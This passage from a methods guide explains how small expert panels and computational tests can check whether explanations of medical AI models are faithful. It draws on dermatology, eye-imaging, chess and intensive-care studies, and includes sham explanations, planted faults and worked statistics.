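A randomised comparison can show that an explanation fails to improve decisions, but it usually needs far more decisions than twelve cardiologists can make. A small panel can still produce evidence against an explanation if the experts do a task whose answer the researcher can check. For example, a cardiologist can use the explanation to predict what the heart-failure model will output for the next patient. If her prediction is wrong, the explanation may be wrong too.

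| Task | What the expert does | Result that counts against the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Blind description | Says how two versions of an image differ, without knowing which one the model rated higher | Changing the described feature directly does not change the model's output |
| Prediction | Uses an explanation to predict the model's behaviour on a new case | Predictions are no better than without the explanation |
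| Staged blind rating | Compares two explanations before learning where each came from | Experts do not prefer the new method |
| Sham explanations | Judges real and sham explanations in a random order | Experts approve of both about equally |
| Planted faults | Looks for errors that the researchers introduced | Experts find no more errors than they do without explanations |

### Describing a difference without knowing what it means

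*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used blind description to audit five AI systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless marks that look like it. Two of the systems were smartphone apps for the public.

For each picture of a patient's skin, an image generator made two counterfactual versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists, working separately, saw the versions side by side without knowing which was which or which classifier they came from. They said which version looked more like a melanoma, then listed every difference they could see.

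The dermatologists described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers merged phrases that meant the same thing, such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", into a list of preset terms. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could pick from this list or type something new. The final vocabulary therefore came from what the dermatologists saw rather than what the researchers expected.

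They most often reported darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. They also reported differences outside the lesion. Some classifiers responded to the texture of the surrounding skin, and most responded to a pink tint across the whole image, which probably reflects lighting or camera settings. A heatmap could hardly have revealed the tint, because it shows which parts of an image influence a model's output, and the tint covered the whole image.

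DeGrave and colleagues then tested the finding about colour by altering the colours of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. Pinker images shifted the output of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and that of another, Scanoma, towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. If the outputs had not changed, that would have shown that the descriptions or the generated images were misleading. The researchers could not test most of the other features this way, because no reliable tool can change, say, a pigment pattern alone.

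The answers to the first question showed that agreement with experts does not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most often about which version looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate.

The audit took a lot of expert time and computing. Each dermatologist described 192 pairs for each of five classifiers, or 960 pairs in total. A set of 20 took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent roughly 24 hours. The team also trained ten image generators, each of which occupied a graphics card for a week to a month. Auditing one classifier with 100 pairs would take each expert about two and a half hours.

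Blind description can find only what experts can see and put into words. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss patterns unique to AI. Some evidence from chess suggests that such patterns exist. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper ones.

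How often experts mention a feature is also a poor guide to how much it matters, because a faint change may affect a classifier's score more than an obvious one. Researchers could add control pairs, in which the two versions look different but get the same score. If the dermatologists reported pinker skin just as often in those pairs, their reports would not be evidence that the classifier relies on the pink tint.

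### Turning descriptions into hypotheses

A description such as "the skin is pinker" does not explain why the model uses the feature. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google (2023) put that question to a panel in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, which studied eight predictions from eye photographs and chest X-rays. Their image generator, StylEx, changes one feature at a time. A clinical specialist said what had changed in the image, and then the whole panel, including engineers and social scientists, discussed why the change might affect the prediction.

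Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) list the panel's four categories of findings in a summary with the same title. The examples come from both accounts.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Known association | Spoke-shaped clouding of the lens raised the predicted chance of a cataract |
| Known in the literature, but worth further statistical study | The accounts do not single out an example |
| New association, worth investigating | A paler eyelid edge raised the predicted chance of high blood sugar |
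| Probable confounding or bias | Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin |

The cataract task was a positive control, a test with a known answer. If the method had failed to find clouding of the lens, its other findings would not have been credible. The eyeliner result shows why the social scientists were useful. Women are more likely than men to have low haemoglobin and to wear eyeliner, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise women. An ophthalmologist might describe the eyeliner correctly but still look for an explanation in the eye.

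However, a panel that knows the result can explain almost anything. A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, as does high blood sugar, so the panel expected the ring to raise the predicted chance of high blood sugar. When the ring lowered it instead, the panel suggested that the sickest patients had left the screening programme, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy. That may be right, and the team could check it in an afternoon by looking at the blood sugar of older patients in the dataset. The panel would have learned more by writing down the direction it expected, and what each explanation implied, before it saw the result.

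Lang and colleagues do not report blinding the specialists who named the changes. They do report that the experts could not interpret some changes, which is reassuring because a panel that can interpret every change is probably not being careful. The best procedure would combine the two studies by having experts describe the differences blind, as the dermatologists did, and then having a mixed panel propose causes for someone else to test.

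Both methods depend on the image generator. *TACE* (2024) criticises StylEx for often changing the shape of the organ, which produces anatomy that does not match any real disease. A radiologist who reports a larger heart might then be describing an artefact of the generator. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing two generated images with each other, so that any change the generator makes to every image appears in both.

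### Predicting what the model will do

An accurate explanation of a model should help people predict the model's behaviour. In a prediction task, the expert studies an explanation and then says what the model will do with a case she has not seen.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tried this with software that searches medical literature. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation of a text into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. A language model described each feature based on the texts that activated it most strongly, for example as reacting to texts about bone tissue. Five medical experts read a description and a new passage, and judged on a four-point scale whether the passage would activate the feature.

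The five experts' averaged answers were correct for 27 of 30 passages, with three missed activations and no false alarms. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the features' actual activations. Random guessing would produce 27 or more correct answers about four times in a million. The clinicians worked with Doctolib, the researchers' employer, which would be a serious problem in a study that collected opinions. It matters less here because the experts' answers were checked against the features' activations, which the experts could not influence.

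Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, in a model with more than 3,000 features. The result shows that experts can use the best descriptions, but a random sample of all the features might have produced a much lower score. The negative passages may also have been easy to reject. The experts' task was based on an automated test in which a negative was any text that left the feature inactive, so a description about bones might be paired with a passage about skin. A passage about cartilage would have been a harder test of whether the description was precise.

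A control group would show how much the descriptions contributed. Half of the experts could receive descriptions swapped between features, which should reduce those experts to guessing. The control matters even more for the heart-failure model, because a cardiologist can often predict an accurate model's output from medical knowledge alone. The researcher should include patients for whom the model and ordinary clinical judgement differ, and compare cardiologists who have seen explanations with those who have seen only predictions. At the dermatologists' pace, 30 such judgements would take about 45 minutes.

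The most ambitious example is from chess, where the model plays better than any human expert. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for new concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero and tested four grandmasters on them. The grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concept. All four improved, but one concept was not learned, which shows that the explanations could fail the test.

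Schut and colleagues don't describe a group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the study had only four players. A stricter version of the study would show some grandmasters strong moves unrelated to the concept.

A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero's move is very likely to be better than a grandmaster's. A cardiologist who learns to predict the heart-failure model's output also learns its mistakes, so medical researchers need to score her predictions of that output separately from her decisions about the patient.

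### Comparing explanations before learning their source

When researchers need experts' opinions, they can at least hide which explanation comes from their own method. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, did this with four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years' experience. Their method groups the internal signals of an intensive-care model into named concepts, such as acute kidney injury. The method they compared it with lists the individual measurements that mattered most. A language model turned each method's output into a short written explanation.

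The specialists compared two explanations for each of 50 patients. In the first stage, without knowing which method had produced which explanation, they chose which had the better reasoning in clinical concepts and which would help more in deciding what to do next. After locking those answers, they saw the analysis behind each explanation and judged which explanation was more faithful to its analysis. The AI judge in the table, a language model, also answered the faithfulness question.

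| Question and judge | New method preferred | Rival preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts, majority of specialists | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Helps with next steps, majority of specialists | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Faithfulness, majority of specialists | 4 | 4 | 42 |
| Faithfulness, AI judge | 15 | 11 | 24 |

By majority vote, the four specialists appear to have seen no difference in faithfulness in 42 of the 50 pairs (84%), while the AI judge called 48% of pairs ties. Most of that gap comes from taking a majority vote. One specialist called 45 pairs ties and another called 41, so the other two had little chance of forming a majority for either explanation. Of those two, one called 23 pairs ties and the other called none. Counted individually, 109 of the specialists' 200 judgements (55%) were ties, which is close to the AI judge's rate.

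A tie could mean that both explanations were accurate, that both were inaccurate or that the specialist could not tell. Specialists agreed with each other on faithfulness slightly less than expected by chance (a kappa of −0.06), so the ties are poor evidence that the two methods were equally good. Offering the three meanings as separate answers would have made the ties informative.

Yeo and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the text matches the analysis it was written from. A text can summarise an analysis accurately even if the analysis misrepresents the model. The specialists had both the text and the analysis, so they could judge whether the two matched, but nothing they saw would have let them judge whether the analysis represented the model correctly.

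Even with the source hidden, the new method had an advantage, because the first question asked which explanation was better at identifying clinical concepts and only the new method named any. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names, the AI judge's preference for the new method fell from 33–15 to 24–23. When they instead let a language model summarise the rival method's measurements for each patient, the judge preferred the rival method by 39–11. Much of the preference was therefore for good labels and fluent summaries. At three minutes a pair, fifty pairs would take each specialist two and a half hours, which would have been better spent comparing explanations with matched wording.

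### Building a sham explanation

A sham has to look like a real explanation, or experts will reject it for the wrong reason. The chart for the 74-year-old woman adds up to her predicted risk of 38%. A sham chart can keep the same total but give the weights to the wrong inputs:

38 = 12 + 2 + 5 + 16 + 3

Here NT-proBNP contributes only 2 points and the X-ray contributes 16. Shuffling the weights is the easiest way to make such charts, but many shuffled charts look absurd. If cardiologists approve of any chart that puts NT-proBNP first, they will reject most shuffled charts on sight, and the researcher will have measured plausibility again.

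A stricter sham is a chart borrowed from another patient with a similar risk. The researcher can match real and sham charts so that NT-proBNP comes first equally often in both. To tell them apart, a cardiologist then has to notice that the chart does not fit this patient, for instance because it gives a large weight to creatinine when the patient's creatinine is normal. A borrowed chart can happen to fit the patient, so the researcher should discard any that closely resemble the patient's own. A written sham must also avoid false statements about the record, unless the study is testing whether experts check facts.

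Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because experts may prefer the real explanations simply for describing the patient well. A colleague who had never seen the model could write such a description from the patient's record. Including a few of these descriptions as a second kind of sham explanation would show whether experts prefer the model's explanation to a sensible guess.

Someone who already has the real charts can make sham ones in perhaps a day, and an expert can judge each one in a minute or two.

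### Planting faults

Researchers can also test whether explanations help experts find a real fault in a model. They might retrain the heart-failure model to add ten points of risk when a nurse drew the blood at night, then explain the altered model with the usual method. One group of cardiologists sees predictions with explanations, and the other sees only predictions. The researchers ask both groups whether they would allow the model's use in their hospital and what is wrong with it.

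The explanations pass if the first group names the fault more often. The researcher also needs an unaltered model for comparison, because experts who are told to look for faults will find some in any model. If eight of twelve cardiologists named the time of the blood test as a fault in the altered model, and seven of twelve named it in the original, where it has no effect, the explanations would have revealed almost nothing.

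This fault is easy to spot if the chart has a bar labelled "time of blood test". It is much harder to spot if the model gets the same information from a proxy such as the ward, as the bail model could get race from other facts about a defendant. A fair test includes both versions. Researchers can also put faults in the explanation, such as a weight gain that is not in the patient's record, to test whether experts check a rationale or only read it.

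Researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of, which are probably cruder than the ones they have missed. Faults that audits have found in real systems, such as the pink tint in the skin images, make better material than invented ones.

### What to tell the experts beforehand

Experts should know before they agree to take part that some of the explanations are deliberately wrong. The interviewer might say, "Some of these explanations describe what the model did, and others we made up. I can't tell you how many of each until we finish." This warning will probably lower approval of both real and sham explanations, so neither approval rate will reflect ordinary use, but comparing the two is still fair.

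Experts who know that half the explanations are sham may try to reject half of them. Withholding the proportion prevents this. Similarly, in *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, five radiologists sorted 103 X-rays into real and computer-generated ones without knowing that 55 were generated.

All the cases should come from old, anonymised records, so that a sham explanation cannot affect anyone's treatment, and an ethics committee should review the whole plan. Individual scores should stay confidential, because an expert who approved most of the shams will not want her head of department to know. At the end, the interviewer should show the shams to each expert, who might otherwise leave with a false belief about what the model uses. The expert should then be able to withdraw her answers.

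### Twelve experts, ten real explanations and ten shams

Suppose twelve cardiologists each judge the same 20 patients, ten with a real explanation and ten with a sham. Six see real explanations for patients 1 to 10 and shams for patients 11 to 20, and the other six see the reverse. Nobody sees two explanations for one patient, and a puzzling patient affects both totals equally. The session takes 30 to 40 minutes.

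| Experts | Real explanations approved | Shams approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 27 of 30 (90%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| The other nine | 69 of 90 (77%) | 66 of 90 (73%) |
| All twelve | 96 of 120 (80%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |

The overall gap is 15 percentage points. A test that treats all 240 answers as independent gives p = 0.009, which looks convincing. But an expert who approves of nearly everything does so 20 times, so her answers are not independent. The researcher should instead calculate one number for each expert: how many more real explanations than shams she approved. Suppose these differences are 6, 5 and 4 for the first three experts, 1 for another three and 0 for the remaining six. The average is 1.5, and a paired *t*-test gives

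*t* = 1.5 / (2.19 / √12) = 2.37

with p = 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1 to 29 percentage points, so the experts can probably tell real explanations from shams, but perhaps only barely. If experts vary this much, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 20 points and will often miss smaller ones.

If half of all explanations were sham, an approval from this panel would raise the chance that an explanation was real from 50% to 55%. An approval from one of the first three experts would raise it to 69%, and an approval from one of the other nine would raise it to 51%. If the experts were guessing, about one in 25 would show a difference of 4 or more, so three in a panel of twelve is more than chance would usually produce. The researcher should still test those three on new cases before treating them as better judges, because she picked them after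 seeing the results.

The shams make the interview more useful, because the researcher can ask the three cardiologists what made them reject a chart. If they all say they compared each bar with the blood result, she can teach that habit to other cardiologists and measure whether their gap widens.

### Checking faithfulness by computer

None of these tasks lets an expert see the model's computation, so any claim about faithfulness also needs a computational test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced one in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018). The researcher replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and draws the heatmap again. This erases what the model learned about the task, so if the heatmap hardly changes, it was not showing what the original model had learned. Some methods failed this test, but passing it is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change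 with the weights and still highlight the wrong places.

In a deletion test, the researcher hides parts of an image, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. The score is the area under the confidence curve, and a lower score suggests a more faithful heatmap. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) showed in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how easily such a test can mislead. They scored heatmaps for a model that classifies breast MRI scans, hiding the patches in four ways. The table gives the scores for a random map and three of the heatmap methods they tested.

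| How the patches were hidden | Random map | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random map, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. This is probably because a scan with black squares is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's confidence collapses whichever squares the researcher hides. The same methods clearly beat the random map with attention masking, which makes the model skip the hidden patches without altering the rest of the scan. A team that tested only with black patches might have discarded two good methods.

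Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the researcher hides the patches. Their figures are a little more encouraging, because Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM took the top two places in all four versions of this test, though not always in the same order. Smaller differences deserve caution, partly because the paper reports two scores for one of the other methods, 0.412 and 0.445, on what seems to be the same test. The study also covers only one model, which was right about only 57% of scans.

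Tables of blood results raise the same difficulty. To hide the 74-year-old's creatinine, a researcher has to replace it with another value, and no patient could have a value of zero. Yeo and colleagues compared deleting a measurement, replacing it with the typical value for all patients, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest other reading. They preferred the last because it keeps the record realistic. A team should report results from at least two such methods and always include a random explanation for comparison.

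These tests take computing time but none of the experts' time, so the team can run them first and use the results to choose cases for the interviews. The most revealing cases are those where a faithful explanation looks odd or an unfaithful one looks familiar. If cardiologists prefer the unfaithful explanations, the team should not use their approval to choose between explanation methods.
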